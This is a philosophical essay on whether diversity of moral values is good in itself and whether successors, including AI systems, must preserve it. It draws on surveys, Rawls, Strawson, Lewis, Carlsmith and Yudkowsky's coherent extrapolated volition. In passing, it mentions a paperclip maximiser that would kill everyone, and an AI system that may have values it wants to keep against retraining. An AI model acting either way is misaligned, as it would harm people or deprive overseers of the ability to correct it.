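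In a 2005 laboratory study by Linda Skitka and two colleagues, students expected to meet someone who disagreed with them on an issue. The stronger their moral conviction on the issue, the further away they chose to sit. This measures a reaction to different values more directly than a question about ethnic groups does. But like the coffee experiment, it doesn't show whether people would prefer a world in which nobody disagreed with them, because people who want distance could get it by living apart.

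The research on conviction makes it implausible that people want diversity in all values. People who think everyone should oppose slavery are unlikely to want some people to favour it for the sake of variety. But most people have convictions of this kind about only some of their values. A woman who puts her friends ahead of her career may have no view about whether other people should do the same, and she might well like a world in which they differ. If people do value diversity of values for its own sake, they probably value it within limits, and a study that covers only abortion and gun control would miss most of it.

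### Whether diversity makes a country better

International surveys suggest much more enthusiasm for diversity, but they ask about diversity of backgrounds. *Diversity and Division in Advanced Economies* (Silver, Fetterolf and Connaughton, 2021) reports a survey that asked 18,850 adults in 17 places whether people of many different backgrounds, such as different ethnic groups, religions and races, made the country "a better place to live". About six in ten or more said yes everywhere except Japan and Greece, and at least eight in ten did in Singapore, Canada, the United States and several other places.

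Opinion is less favourable elsewhere. AMES News' *Familiarity with diversity breeds acceptance* (2025) reports a 2018 survey of eleven emerging economies, in which 42 per cent of people thought growing diversity made their country better, 22 per cent thought it made it worse, and 30 per cent saw no difference. In Jordan and Lebanon, which had taken in many Syrian refugees, seven in ten or more said it made things worse. According to Big Think's *What 11 emerging countries think about increased diversity*, people who mixed most with other groups had the most positive views, though people who already liked diversity may also have sought more contact.

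People may think diversity makes their country "a better place to live" because of the restaurants, the workforce or the conversation, so a yes doesn't show whether they value diversity for its own sake. Approving of varied groups also doesn't imply approving of varied values. In most of the places Silver and colleagues describe, more people saw strong conflicts between supporters of different political parties than between ethnic groups. In the United States, 90 per cent saw such conflicts between parties and 71 per cent between ethnic groups. Parties differ over values more than ethnic groups as such do, so people may like ethnic variety but find variety in values exhausting. But the survey didn't include a question about whether people would want all their fellow citizens to support the same party.

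### Asking people for their reasons

Other research tests which reasons for diversity people prefer. Starck, Sinclair and Shelton (2021), in *How university diversity rationales inform student preferences and outcomes*, showed Americans statements from two imaginary universities, one that valued diversity because it improves education and one that valued it on moral grounds such as justice. In the first experiment, 75 per cent of White participants would rather have attended the university that gave the educational reason, as would 61 per cent in the second. Black participants, who were included in a later experiment, felt more positively about the university that gave the moral reason.

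The moral reason isn't a terminal one, because wanting diversity for the sake of justice is still wanting it for the sake of something else. Both universities' statements concerned varied groups, and neither presented a mixture of people as good in itself. So we can't learn from the experiments how many people would have preferred a statement that did.

People's preferred reasons for diversity may also reflect their other commitments. Stanford University's *Common diversity argument linked to beliefs that maintain inequality* describes later research by Starck and others on White Americans. Participants who were more favourable to racial hierarchy tended to prefer the practical reason for diversity to the moral one, whether or not they supported diversity policies. So we can't simply take people's stated reasons for wanting diversity at face value.

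Research on attitudes to nature comes closer to measuring belief in intrinsic value. Baum and Owe cite moral psychology research as a sign of broad support for the intrinsic value of biodiversity. In that research, 121 scientists, campaigners and officials working on conservation in nine European countries sorted 42 statements by how well each matched their own views. Many in all three groups agreed that every species has a right to exist whether or not it benefits humans. But that belief gives them a reason to save each species without giving them a reason to value variety. One group of researchers firmly rejected the statement that biodiversity is good "no matter what", because conserving it can cost more than it is worth. They could still have thought biodiversity good for its own sake, as one value among others. And people who chose to work in conservation probably care more about nature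 than most.

### Why people might change their minds

A survey records what people want before they reflect. People who say they want a world of different values may be picturing varied lives, and they might lose interest once they learned that the shared-values world has those too. Others who dislike moral diversity because it leads to quarrels might, on reflection, welcome it in a world without quarrels.

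Attitudes to ethnic diversity have shifted quickly, and attitudes to moral diversity could be just as changeable. In Japan and Greece, the share of people who thought diversity made their country better rose by at least ten percentage points in four years. Pew Research Center's *How Americans view racial diversity ahead of the country's 250th anniversary* reports that 75 per cent of Americans in late 2025 called racial and ethnic diversity good for the country, about the same share as in 2019, but the share who called it very good had fallen from 57 to 48 per cent. Some people who changed their views may have thought harder about the question, while others may have followed their party or the news.

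*Diversity? Great for Most Just Less So for Me*, a 2025 paper, tested whether people feel differently about diversity when they think about it abstractly rather than concretely. Earlier experiments in the series found an effect on attitudes, but the fifth, with White Americans only, found none. If the effect is real, it is a problem for the philosophers' cases, because a question about a planet that nobody will ever visit is very abstract.

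### An experiment on two planets

A better study would ask directly about the bottom row of the grid of worlds. Participants would read about two distant planets they will never visit, one like the mixed-values world and the other like the shared-values world. The researchers would randomly vary two things. The first is whether only the mixed-values planet benefits from discovery and the correction of mistakes, or both planets do. The second is whether the people of the shared-values planet hold the participant's own values, apart from any wish for other people to differ, or values the participant dislikes.

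Suppose, as an invented example, that these percentages of participants chose the mixed planet:

| Values on the uniform planet | Only the mixed planet benefits | Both planets benefit |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The participant's own | 60% | 50% |
| Values the participant dislikes | 90% | 85% |

Participants who were indifferent between the planets should split evenly if they had to pick one. The split is even here when both planets benefit and the uniform one shares the participant's values, so these results would give no sign of a terminal preference for diversity. The high figures in the second row would come from dislike of the other planet's values rather than of uniformity. But if the 50 per cent were 75 per cent, many participants would be choosing a mixed planet over one where everyone agreed with them, and gaining nothing by it. That would be good evidence that they value moral diversity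 for its own sake.

The researchers could test how much diversity matters to participants by making life on the mixed planet slightly worse. *Ingroup preferences, segregation, and intergroup contact in neighborhoods and civic organizations* (2025) uses a suitable method, although it studies demographic diversity. Participants repeatedly chose between two imaginary neighbourhoods or clubs whose cost, travel time, and mix of ages, ethnic groups and education levels varied at random. With enough choices, researchers can estimate how much each feature counts. If participants gave up the mixed planet once its people were even slightly worse off, they would be using diversity only as a tiebreaker, as one of the capsule experiment's researchers does.

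Participants might not believe the stipulations, so after choosing they should say how dull, oppressive or error-prone they think the uniform planet is. The researchers can then see whether people who think it is none of these still prefer the mixed one. The study should also include people from many countries and religions, since students at one American university don't represent humanity well. Participants should then hear the best arguments on both sides and answer again a month later. If most still chose the mixed planet, it would be hard to attribute their first answer to confusion.

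## Can one think a value right and want others to reject it?

Anyone who picks a planet with mixed values over one where everybody shares their own is choosing a world that includes people whose values they consider worse. This is odd, because if you think cruelty is wrong, it's hard to see why you should be glad that other people approve of it. Baum and Owe notice the difficulty. Moral views include views about what is good in itself, so if you are confident in yours, you must think people who disagree are pursuing ends that are immoral, or at least not the best.

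You can believe something and want others not to believe it without contradicting yourself. A poker player, for example, can know his hand is weak and hope nobody else does. But values also involve wants. Someone who thinks cruelty is wrong wants less of it, and people who approve of cruelty tend to cause more. If this person also wants moral diversity, the two wants conflict.

The conflict is milder when people differ only in how much weight they give each value, as the monk and the explorer do, because neither has to reject a value outright.

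### Putting up with a view and being glad of it

People who call themselves tolerant may not welcome other people's values, even if they think they do. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Toleration* explains that we can tolerate only what we object to, since without an objection we are indifferent or approving. A tolerant person thinks a practice is wrong, has reasons to accept it anyway, and recognises a limit beyond which those reasons no longer justify accepting it. So a tolerant person can wish that nobody held the view they tolerate.

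The political philosopher John Rawls makes a related point about belief in *Justice as Fairness* (2001). He says that people can consistently think their own religion or philosophy true and also think it unreasonable to enforce it through the state. One of his examples is Pope Boniface VIII's 1302 declaration that there is no salvation outside the church. Rawls replies to anyone who wants to govern by this doctrine that it would be unreasonable to impose it on citizens who are bound to disagree, and he can say this without claiming that the doctrine is false.

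A believer could accept this reply and vote for religious freedom. But she thinks her neighbours are losing their souls, so she can't be glad that they reject the church. Her position is consistent and tolerant, but she hopes that they will all freely join the church, which would leave no religious diversity.

The encyclopedia also describes a warmer attitude, "reserved esteem", in which people find another way of life valuable and partly attractive but still prefer their own. Someone with this attitude could be sorry to see a rival view disappear.

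### Ideals of life and duties to others

In *Social Morality and Individual Ideal* (1961), the Oxford philosopher P. F. Strawson argues that someone can hold firmly to one ideal of life and still strongly want other, incompatible ideals to have firm supporters too. His examples of ideals include service to others, personal honour, ascetic retreat, power, refined luxury and closeness to nature. The same person may feel drawn to several of them, sometimes within a day, but nobody can live by them all.

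Strawson's example is the failed friendship between the philosopher Bertrand Russell and the novelist D. H. Lawrence. Russell decided that what Lawrence said had no merit, and Lawrence told Russell to go back to mathematics. Strawson thinks an onlooker could say that each man was right. It would be absurd to hope for a reconciliation between their outlooks, but "not absurd to desire that both should exist, in conflict".

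This is a wish for different values, not only different lives. Strawson admits that people with conflicting ideals may get in each other's way, but he answers that we can take one side in a conflict and still want both sides to exist.

It is less clear whether Strawson values variety itself or each of the ideals that attract him. He says that any loss of variety would make human life poorer, which suggests that he values variety itself. But his wish for ideals to have supporters starts from sympathy with particular ideals, so it gives him little reason to want supporters for an ideal that appeals to nobody.

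Strawson's wish also concerns ideals, not the basic rules that let people live together. He thinks almost any moral system must include some duty to help others and not to injure them, along with some form of honesty and justice. Without such rules, nobody could pursue an ideal.

In *A Theory of Justice*, Rawls (1999) makes a similar distinction. He thinks it is good for people to have different conceptions of their own good, but not different conceptions of what is right. People make conflicting claims on one another and need shared principles to settle them. Acting justly also makes sense only if most other people do so, which gives each of us a reason to want others to share our sense of justice. We have no such reason to want everyone to agree on whether a life spent on botany is better than one spent sailing.

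But Rawls welcomes these differences because no person can develop every human talent. We benefit from what other people do, and we enjoy it as if they were developing a part of us that we had no time to develop ourselves. Like Raz's point about the monk and the explorer, this argument supports varied lives more than varied values.

### Whether the answer depends on the theory of ethics

A commenter under *The Intrinsic Value of Diversity* asked whether Schwitzgebel's position assumes moral anti-realism, the view that there are no moral facts for people to get right or wrong. What people disagree about matters at least as much as whether anti-realism is true, though the position might seem to assume it because if nobody is mistaken, there are no mistakes to regret. The table shows how well confidence in one's own view fits with wanting others to differ.

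| | One correct answer | Several permissible answers | No fact of the matter |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| **Taste** (Bach or the blues) | Fits, though some people miss some beauty | Fits | Fits |
| **Ideals of life** (prayer or discovery) | Fits only if diversity is worth some people having lesser ideals | Fits | Fits |
| **Duties to others** (not being cruel) | Clashes, because some people approve of wrongs | Fits, unless people need a common rule | Clashes with one's own hatred of cruelty |

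The wish is easiest to defend if several answers are permissible. The explorer can then be sure her ranking of goods is a good one to live by without thinking the monk is mistaken. Even so, people sometimes need to agree on one answer. A country can choose to drive on the left or the right, but its drivers must all use the same side. Rawls thinks questions of justice also need a common answer.

If there is one correct answer, anyone who wants disagreement wants some people to be wrong. That may matter little in questions of taste, but it matters a lot when the disagreement is about cruelty. Someone who favors diversity only when choosing between otherwise equally good worlds would never accept more approval of cruelty for the sake of diversity, because a world where more people approve of cruelty is otherwise worse.

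Anti-realism gives little reason to want disagreement about cruelty either. Someone who believes there are no moral facts can still hate cruelty, and hating it usually includes hating other people's approval of it, even if they haven't made a factual error. So the answer to the commenter is probably no. A realist who thinks several ideals are permissible can want people to differ about them, and an anti-realist has no better reason than a realist to want people to differ about cruelty.

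### If everyone valued diversity

Everyone could value diversity of values for its own sake without defeating that aim, even though they would then have a value in common. The value they share is second-order, meaning that it concerns what other people's first-order values should be. The diversity they want is in first-order values, which concern things like family and truth. For example, one neighbour could put family first, another truth, another beauty and another God, and each could be glad that the other three differ.

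Their agreement does make them slightly more alike. Suppose two groups of equal size have five basic commitments each and none in common. If the distance between them is the proportion of commitments they don't share, it is 1, and the measure that multiplies shares by distances gives a diversity of 0.25. If both groups then come to value diversity, they share one commitment out of eleven, so the distance falls to 10/11 and the diversity to about 0.227. Someone who wanted the highest score would hope that only one group came to value diversity, but most people who like variety probably wouldn't mind the difference.

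People can also share this value for different reasons. One person may be drawn to many ideals, as Strawson was, while another believes that God made people different on purpose. When people agree on political principles from different starting points, Rawls calls it an "overlapping consensus". *Diversity and the Limits of Liberal Toleration* (Besch 2010) similarly argues that theories of toleration should respect diversity in their foundations as well as in their application.

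A difficulty arises if someone demands diversity at every level, so that for any value, some people hold it and others don't. If everyone accepted this demand, it would not be met, because the demand is itself a value and everyone would hold it. Its supporters must therefore hope that they never persuade everybody. This is not paradoxical, since people who love an empty beach must also hope that others don't share their taste.

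But the demand has unattractive results. It requires some people to value uniformity, and if they got their way, no diversity would be left, so its supporters would have to want these people to exist and also to fail. Strawson comes close to this when he calls the lover of diversity "the natural, though perhaps the sympathetic, enemy" of anyone who tries to impose a single ideal on a whole society. The demand would also require some people to value cruelty. Someone who wants people to differ only in their ideals of life avoids both results.

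### The last dissenter

The Simpson index, a common measure of diversity, shows which differences matter most to someone who cares only about how diverse people are. It is 1 minus the sum of the squares of each group's share of the population, which equals the chance that two random draws pick people from different groups. Suppose 100 people are divided between two value systems, and one person in the smaller group (or in either group, if they are equal) converts to the other.

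| Split before | Index before | Split after | Index after | Loss |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 50 to 50 | 0.5000 | 51 to 49 | 0.4998 | 0.0002 |
| 75 to 25 | 0.3750 | 76 to 24 | 0.3648 | 0.0102 |
| 90 to 10 | 0.1800 | 91 to 9 | 0.1638 | 0.0162 |
| 99 to 1 | 0.0198 | 100 to 0 | 0 | 0.0198 |

Converting the last dissenter lowers the index 99 times as much as converting one person does when the groups are the same size. Under Weitzman's formula, which ignores group size, only the last conversion lowers the score at all.

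The calculation doesn't depend on what the dissenter believes. The loss is 0.0198 whether the dissenter is the only abolitionist in a town that approves of slavery or the only defender of slavery in a town of abolitionists. So valuing diversity, taken by itself, gives the most protection to the rarest view, whatever its merits.

Other values can outweigh this protection. Suppose the world gains 1 unit of value when the last person who approves of cruelty changes their mind. The change still improves the world overall unless a full point on the index is worth more than about 50 units. But on this view the change also loses something of value, even if the loss is small, and many people who like moral diversity would deny that.

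### Which views count

Most defenders of moral diversity therefore set limits. In *The Intrinsic Value of Diversity*, Schwitzgebel adds "Nazis not welcome" when he describes Bailey and Nguyen's position. He himself defends moral diversity at least "within the bounds of reasonable disagreement". An opponent could reply that if variety were good in itself, the variety Nazis add would be good too, so anyone who excludes them must really care about something else, such as whether people's values are sound.

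A defender of diversity could say that Nazis add some value but do far more harm. This keeps the value of diversity unconditional but implies that a world without Nazis lacks something good. The alternative is that only variety among decent value systems is good. Baum and Owe might object, since they think a thing's value isn't intrinsic if it depends on context. But variety among decent value systems is also a feature of a group, and someone could think this feature is good wherever it occurs.

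Suppose 60 people put contemplation first, 39 put discovery first, and one loves cruelty. If that last person comes to put discovery first, the Simpson index for the whole population falls from 0.488 to 0.480. If we count only people with decent values, the index rises from 0.478 to 0.480, so no diversity is lost when the lover of cruelty reforms. But if everyone came to put contemplation first, this restricted index would fall to zero, although nobody's values had become less decent. Someone who regretted that change would care about variety as well as decency, so counting only decent values doesn't have to reduce the value of diversity to something else.

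In *The Idea of Public Reason Revisited*, Rawls (1997) calls a doctrine reasonable if it accepts constitutional democracy and the laws that go with it. Reasonable citizens offer one another terms of cooperation that they think others could accept as free equals, and they keep to those terms if others do. The believer who thinks her neighbours are losing their souls can pass this test, and so can the neighbours, whoever is right about salvation. Because "reasonable" here does not mean "correct", a limit to reasonable values can leave room for variety even if only one value system is correct.

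Forst argues in *Political Liberalism* that Rawls's conception of justice determines which doctrines are reasonable. The limit on diversity therefore comes from justice, not from diversity itself. Diversity within that limit can still be valuable, just as honestly earned money keeps its value under a law against theft, but the argument doesn't explain why such diversity would be good.

Rawls's later work doesn't supply that explanation. He thought that people who reason freely will always end up with different religions and philosophies. He attributed this to "the burdens of judgment", which include complicated evidence, vague concepts and the number of values that bear on a question (Mandle and Reidy 2014, *Reasonable pluralism*). *The Burdens of Judgment and Fallibilism* cites the philosopher Charles Larmore's view that these burdens let liberals avoid relying on scepticism or value pluralism.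 So someone can accept that reasonable people will disagree and still be confident in their own view.

Mandle and Reidy also report that Rawls said this pluralism was not a disaster, because people who disagree can still live together in a stable and roughly just society. That doesn't make pluralism good for its own sake. Rawls did think that a free society could come to share one comprehensive doctrine only through oppression, but that is an objection to the means, and nobody in the shared-values world used force. Although he would have found such a world very hard to believe in, his later arguments give us no reason to regret it.

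The limit may also be hard to draw. *Reasonable Pluralism and the Domain of the Political* argues that reasonable people disagree about most political questions too, and that the points they agree on are few and very abstract. Rawls came to accept a family of reasonable conceptions of justice rather than one. He thought new ones must be able to appear, because otherwise society might silence groups with new claims. So we can't simply ask people to agree about justice and differ about everything else.

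People may also draw the limit around their own opinions. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy warns that refusing to tolerate the intolerant can be dangerous, because people often label others intolerant out of their own intolerance. In a town that approved of slavery, a rule that protected only views the neighbours thought decent might well have excluded a lone abolitionist. Rawls doubts that anyone could justify slavery with reasons that the enslaved could accept as free and equal citizens, so his test would instead exclude the slaveholders, even if they outnumbered the abolitionist 99 to 1.

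## Whether successors must keep human values diverse

People who want others to differ within decent limits may also want this to continue long after their own deaths. The argument that successors have to keep it going is short:

1. People value diversity of values for its own sake.
2. Successors ought to preserve whatever people value for its own sake.
3. So successors ought to preserve diversity of values.

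Surveys haven't settled whether people value diversity in this way. Even if they do, the premise that successors must preserve whatever anyone values is false. Some people value revenge for its own sake, but hardly anyone thinks successors must continue their feuds. Other people want everyone on Earth to share their faith, and successors couldn't satisfy both them and the people who want values to stay diverse.

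### What we want and what successors owe

A defender could limit the premise to things worth valuing, but then the argument no longer needs its claim about what people value. If diversity is worth valuing, successors have a reason to preserve it whether or not we ever cared about it. The defender could instead limit the premise to what people would still value after thinking it through with more knowledge and time. That version requires that people would still want diversity, which we don't yet know.

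Even a value that survives reflection may not bind anyone else. Suppose a couple love their orchard for its own sake. They have a good reason to leave it to the grandchild most likely to look after it, and to teach all their grandchildren to love it. But if the grandchild who inherits it dislikes fruit trees and sells it, she doesn't obviously wrong her grandparents unless she promised to keep it. People who value diversity likewise have a reason to bring up or build successors who will preserve it, while they can still influence who comes next. But this doesn't by itself give successors a duty to preserve it. An argument for that duty needs a further premise, such as that successors promised to preserve diversity, that they owe it to us out of gratitude, or that diversity really is good.

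"Preserve" is also ambiguous. Successors could keep people's values diverse or keep the human fondness for diversity, and doing one doesn't guarantee the other. An heir could likewise keep an orchard without caring about it, or love orchards without owning one.

### Four duties

"Preserving diversity" could mean any of four duties, and some demand much more than others.

| Duty | What would breach it | Could people still freely come to agree? |
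| --- | --- | --- |
| Not destroying existing value systems | Killing, coercing or reprogramming the people who hold them | Yes |
| Leaving room for new ones | Banning new outlooks, or taking all the resources they would need | Yes |
| Passing on the love of diversity | Bringing up children who don't care whether people differ | Yes, though they would be sorry about it |
| Producing variety deliberately | Standing by while everyone comes to agree | No |

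Only a duty to produce variety rules out letting people freely come to agree. Successors would have to step in when people were about to agree, perhaps by raising some children to dissent. Passing on a love of diversity is less intrusive, and everyone can share that love while differing about other things. In the shared-values world, nobody minds that everyone agrees. If the inhabitants' ancestors loved diversity, either somebody failed to pass that love on or people thought about it and gave it up.

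The argument from what people value is most useful for the two more demanding duties. Ordinary respect for people is enough to defend the duties not to destroy value systems and to leave room for new ones.

### Respecting people who love paperclips

In *Being nicer than Clippy*, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith describes what this respect involves. "Clippy" is a nickname for Yudkowsky's paperclip maximiser, which would kill everyone if that meant more paperclips. Carlsmith imagines a sect of humans who also love paperclips but are kind and obey the law. They spend their spare money on paperclips and stack the boxes in their backyards. By ordinary liberal standards this is their own business, like collecting stamps. Carlsmith thinks a nice person gives some weight to what others want just because they want it. Such a person wouldn't take the sect's paperclips, and would help its members when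 doing so was easy.

This view concerns how to treat people whose values differ from ours once they exist, and it gives us no reason to create them. Suppose the members of the sect grow old and their children all prefer gardening. Nobody has failed to respect anyone, but someone who wants the world to contain many value systems will be sorry. They might even be tempted to stop the children from leaving the sect, which would be disrespectful. Carlsmith calls preferences about what other people do with things that are properly theirs "meddling preferences". Wanting other people to hold different values is one, because it concerns what goes on in their heads.

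Carlsmith then supposes that the sect grows rich by honest means until it controls most of the future's resources. Everyone else keeps a backyard that is enormous by present standards, and the rest of the universe becomes paperclips. He thinks this would be a catastrophic waste, but very different from a future in which the sect murdered everybody. The sect has not destroyed any value system, and it has left some room for new ones. It is harder to say whether it has left enough, because respect for others forbids the sect from seizing their backyards but doesn't settle how to divide galaxies that nobody owns.

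### Old birds and poultry-keepers

If we want successors to love diversity, we may have to make them love it, and C. S. Lewis thought such power over later generations was dangerous. In *The Abolition of Man* (1943), he imagines one generation learning to make its descendants whatever it pleases, through eugenics and a perfected psychology. A few hundred "Conditioners" would then rule billions of people not yet born. Later generations might have wonderful machines, but the Conditioners would already have decided how those machines would be used.

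Parents and teachers have always shaped children, but Lewis thinks they used to hand on standards that also applied to themselves, like "old birds teaching young birds to fly". The Conditioners would stand outside every standard and choose which kind of conscience to produce. In a passage that Carlsmith quotes in an essay on the book, Lewis compares this to a poultry keeper raising birds for purposes the birds know nothing about.

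Lewis would not have objected to a world where everyone had the same values. He believed that the traditional moralities of East and West already shared a core, which he called the Tao, and that nobody could invent a new value any more than a new primary colour. He objected to people who manufacture values, and that objection applies to some pluralists. A teacher who thinks variety is good, and lives by that belief, can pass on her own love of diversity. A planner who wants a varied population might instead give some children a love of God and others a love of discovery. She need not share the devotion she gives the future monk, and he doesn't know why he has it. If she told him that she had made him devout to balance the explorers, he might find it hard to go on praying. Lewis's objection therefore applies much more strongly to producing variety deliberately than to teaching people to value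 it.

Carlsmith thinks Lewis calls too many things tyranny. He imagines a boulder rolling towards a button that will create Alice, who cares only about paperclips. You can divert it to another button that will create Bob, who loves joy and beauty and would be glad to exist. If you do, you choose what Bob will value, but you don't override anyone's existing values, as you would if you broke into Alice's house and altered her brain while she slept. Carlsmith also thinks Bob is as free as anyone else, because he thinks and decides for himself, even though you could predict his decisions.

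Young children are harder to classify because they have few settled values for a parent to respect, and the parent can't avoid shaping the values they develop. If we don't influence what successors value, chance, natural selection or other people will, and Carlsmith sees no reason to think that these influences are always better.

So creating successors who love diversity need not be an imposition, any more than raising children to be kind is. It would become one if they stopped caring about diversity after reflection and something we had left in place changed them back. Lewis allowed people to revise a morality from within, as a great poet changes a language he loves. Pluralists could allow the same, teaching successors to value diversity while leaving them able to stop.

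But Carlsmith says a dictator who filled the future with happy, loyal copies of himself might still be a tyrant, even if all the copies were glad to exist. He also points out that training an AI is often more like altering Alice than creating Bob. Developers repeatedly adjust an existing system, which may at some stage have values it wants to keep. If such a system matters morally, training it to love pluralism could wrong it.

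### What an AI should do when people's wishes conflict

Instead of choosing values for the future, we could try to find out what people would want on reflection. Yudkowsky (2004) proposed this as a goal for a superintelligent AI in *Coherent Extrapolated Volition*. In his simplest example, Fred wants a diamond and asks for box A, not knowing that the diamond is in box B. Yudkowsky says that Fred's decision is to take box A, but his volition is to take box B. "Extrapolating" Fred's volition means working out what he would choose if he knew more.

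The AI would predict what everyone alive would want if they knew more, thought faster, were more like the people they wished they were, and "had grown up farther together", then act where these wishes agreed. The aim is to avoid making today's opinions permanent. Arbital's *Extrapolated volition (normative moral theory)* gives the example of the ancient Greeks telling a superintelligence to promote glorious deaths in battle. Our enthusiasm for pluralism could be a similar mistake, which is a reason to leave it open to revision on reflection.

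Yudkowsky wants the AI to leave people's options open where their wishes diverge or where it can't predict what they would want. In the example from Arbital's *Coherent extrapolated volition (alignment target)*, nearly everyone would want the AI to stop a paperclip maximiser from killing them, but people might never agree on the best pizza toppings. So the AI should prevent the killing and let people choose their own toppings.

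Yudkowsky's measure of agreement counts how strong and clear people's preferences are, as well as how many people hold them. A weak and confused preference held by 60 per cent of people might lose to a strong and clear one held by 10 per cent. He also wants preventing something to require less agreement than bringing it about. If 60 per cent of people mildly wished that everyone shared their religion, and 10 per cent strongly wished to keep their own, the AI would probably not convert anybody under these rules.

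But the rules protect minorities less than they seem to. While finishing the paper, Yudkowsky decided that they might not belong in the AI's starting procedure, because people should be able to rewrite that procedure if enough of them agreed. He admitted that if 80 per cent of people turned out to be selfish even on reflection, they might vote to exclude the other 20 per cent or make them selfish too. A questioner found this disturbing and wanted guaranteed rights. Yudkowsky refused to include them because he thought that choosing rights for humanity would amount to taking over the world, and that if he listed ten he would get at least three wrong. He guessed that people's reflective wishes would soon lead to a bill of rights anyway. As a last safeguard, the programmers might appoint someone to review the predicted outcome and switch the AI off if it was terrible.

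Yudkowsky's proposal would therefore keep differences by default but wouldn't guarantee that any value system survived. The AI would deliberately create variety only if people would want it on reflection. If everyone would freely come to share one value system and not mind, the AI would have no reason to stop them. Agreement might even be more likely because the AI would predict how people would grow up together, influencing one another.

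The procedure also has to start from somebody's wishes, and Yudkowsky starts from those of living humans. To Carlsmith, the programmers look rather like Lewis's Conditioners, because even a procedure that includes everyone alive lets one generation influence all the later ones. He also asks why it should include only humans. He thinks that if we already shared the world with AIs that mattered morally, it would be hard to exclude them just for having different values, since the same reasoning would exclude many people.

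### How likely people are to agree

A duty to produce variety would matter most if free people tended to end up with the same values. In Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise* (2025), MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse argue that people probably won't. They think that even in fairly good conditions, most people with power are unlikely to come to hold the correct view of what makes the future good and be motivated to act on it.

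People today agree that health, wealth and freedom are good. But these things help with almost any goal, so the agreement may not last once everyone has plenty of them and turns to what they want for its own sake. Some present agreement also comes from pressure to conform. The Mormon Church endorsed polygamy until the United States government pressed it to stop, and in 1890 its president had a revelation against the practice. Most Mormons now disapprove of it.

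MacAskill and Moorhouse add that people have hardly begun to reflect, and that small differences between them could become huge as they reflect further. They compare this to two people walking from the same spot in directions five degrees apart, who are less than a metre apart after ten metres but nearly nine miles apart after a hundred miles. Superintelligent advisers could help people reflect much further, and people might also diverge by altering their own minds in different ways.

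This comparison assumes that people who start with different values won't come to agree as they reflect. MacAskill and Moorhouse argue that they might not. If there is one correct morality, it may be so strange that people who discover it don't want to follow it. Someone buying a birthday present for their partner might suspect that, after years of reflection, they would see no reason to favour their partner over a stranger, and still buy the present. If there is no correct morality, nothing will lead people with different starting points to the same values. Even two utilitarians, who both want as much pleasure in the world as possible, could disagree for ever about which experiences are best.

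That makes exact agreement improbable, but Forethought sets a very strict standard for agreement. The standard matters to the two utilitarians because each would regard the other's ideal future as mostly wasted, but someone who loves moral diversity would see two people with nearly the same values. Even without exact agreement, people's values could become far more alike than they are now, as they would in a future containing only slightly different kinds of utilitarians.

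If large differences remain, people may not have to fight over them. In one of MacAskill and Moorhouse's examples, people with ordinary values get the Milky Way and a small group of utilitarians gets all the other galaxies we can reach. Each group gets nearly everything it wants. Such bargains are harder when both groups want as many galaxies as possible for incompatible purposes. They could also go badly wrong if one group threatened to create things the other hated. Forethought recommends preventing such threats even if that requires some sacrifice.

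### Agreement by reflection, by selection and by design

If successors ended up with one value system, it would matter how they got there. They might reason their way to it, those with other values might gradually be outnumbered, or somebody might design minds that all valued the same things. The loss of diversity could also be bad without anyone having failed in a duty to preserve it.

| How values become the same | If diversity is good for its own sake | If diversity is only a means | If what matters is respect for people |
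| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Free reflection | A loss, but a betrayal only if successors had a duty to produce variety | No betrayal, if they have no mistakes left to find | No betrayal |
| Selection | A loss, and perhaps a betrayal if they could easily have prevented it | A betrayal if they carelessly let useful rivals disappear | No betrayal, unless the winners pushed others out |
| Design | A loss, and a betrayal unless something more important required it | A betrayal if the designers could be wrong | A betrayal if they altered people against their will, but less clear if they only made new minds |

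Free reflection is the hardest of these to call a betrayal. People who now love diversity can foresee that they might stop loving it, much as humans could foresee what the Superhappies would do to them. But in this case they would stop for reasons they themselves found convincing. To prevent that, somebody would have to stop them from thinking or hide the arguments from them.

Selection can make values more uniform without changing anyone's mind. Forethought points out that people who care about the distant future may save more and have more children, which spreads their values. Suppose half the population holds values that lead it to grow by 2 per cent a year, while the other half grows by 1 per cent. The faster group makes up 73 per cent of the population after a century and 99.3 per cent after five centuries. By then, the chance that two randomly chosen people have different values has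 fallen from 0.5 to about 0.014, yet the slower group has grown to 145 times its original size. This outcome would satisfy someone who wants each outlook to have many adherents, but not someone who wants the population to be evenly mixed.

Growth can't continue at these rates forever, and once land or energy runs short, the larger group may leave the smaller one with nothing. Successors could prevent this by reserving a share of resources for minorities. People who value diversity only as a means also have a good reason to want such a reserve, because saving more and having more children don't make a group's values correct.

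Design could make values uniform much faster, and designers who later noticed a mistake might find nobody left who disagreed with them. This resembles the risk of having too few powerholders. It also matters whether the designers replaced anyone. If they reprogrammed existing people, they would breach the duty not to destroy value systems. If they only added billions of identical minds to a varied human population, all human value systems could survive, though the people who held them might soon have little influence.

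AI companies already try to design values. In January 2026 Anthropic published *Claude's constitution*, which describes the character and values it wants its AI model Claude to have. Amanda Askell wrote most of it, and Carlsmith wrote significant parts. In a passage that Zvi Mowshowitz quotes in *The Claude Constitution's Ethical Framework*, they hope that Claude will be ethical in a way that many people "across ethical traditions" would recognise as sensible and open-minded. They add that Claude, like a human, can try to be good without first answering the deep questions of moral philosophy.

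This hope is closer to respecting people who differ than to wanting them to differ. An AI could treat the monk and the explorer equally well, and help each on their own terms, while every copy of it had the same values. Those copies would not reduce human diversity as long as people kept forming their own values. But if most people took moral advice from the same AI, they might gradually come to share its outlook, even if it never tried to persuade them.
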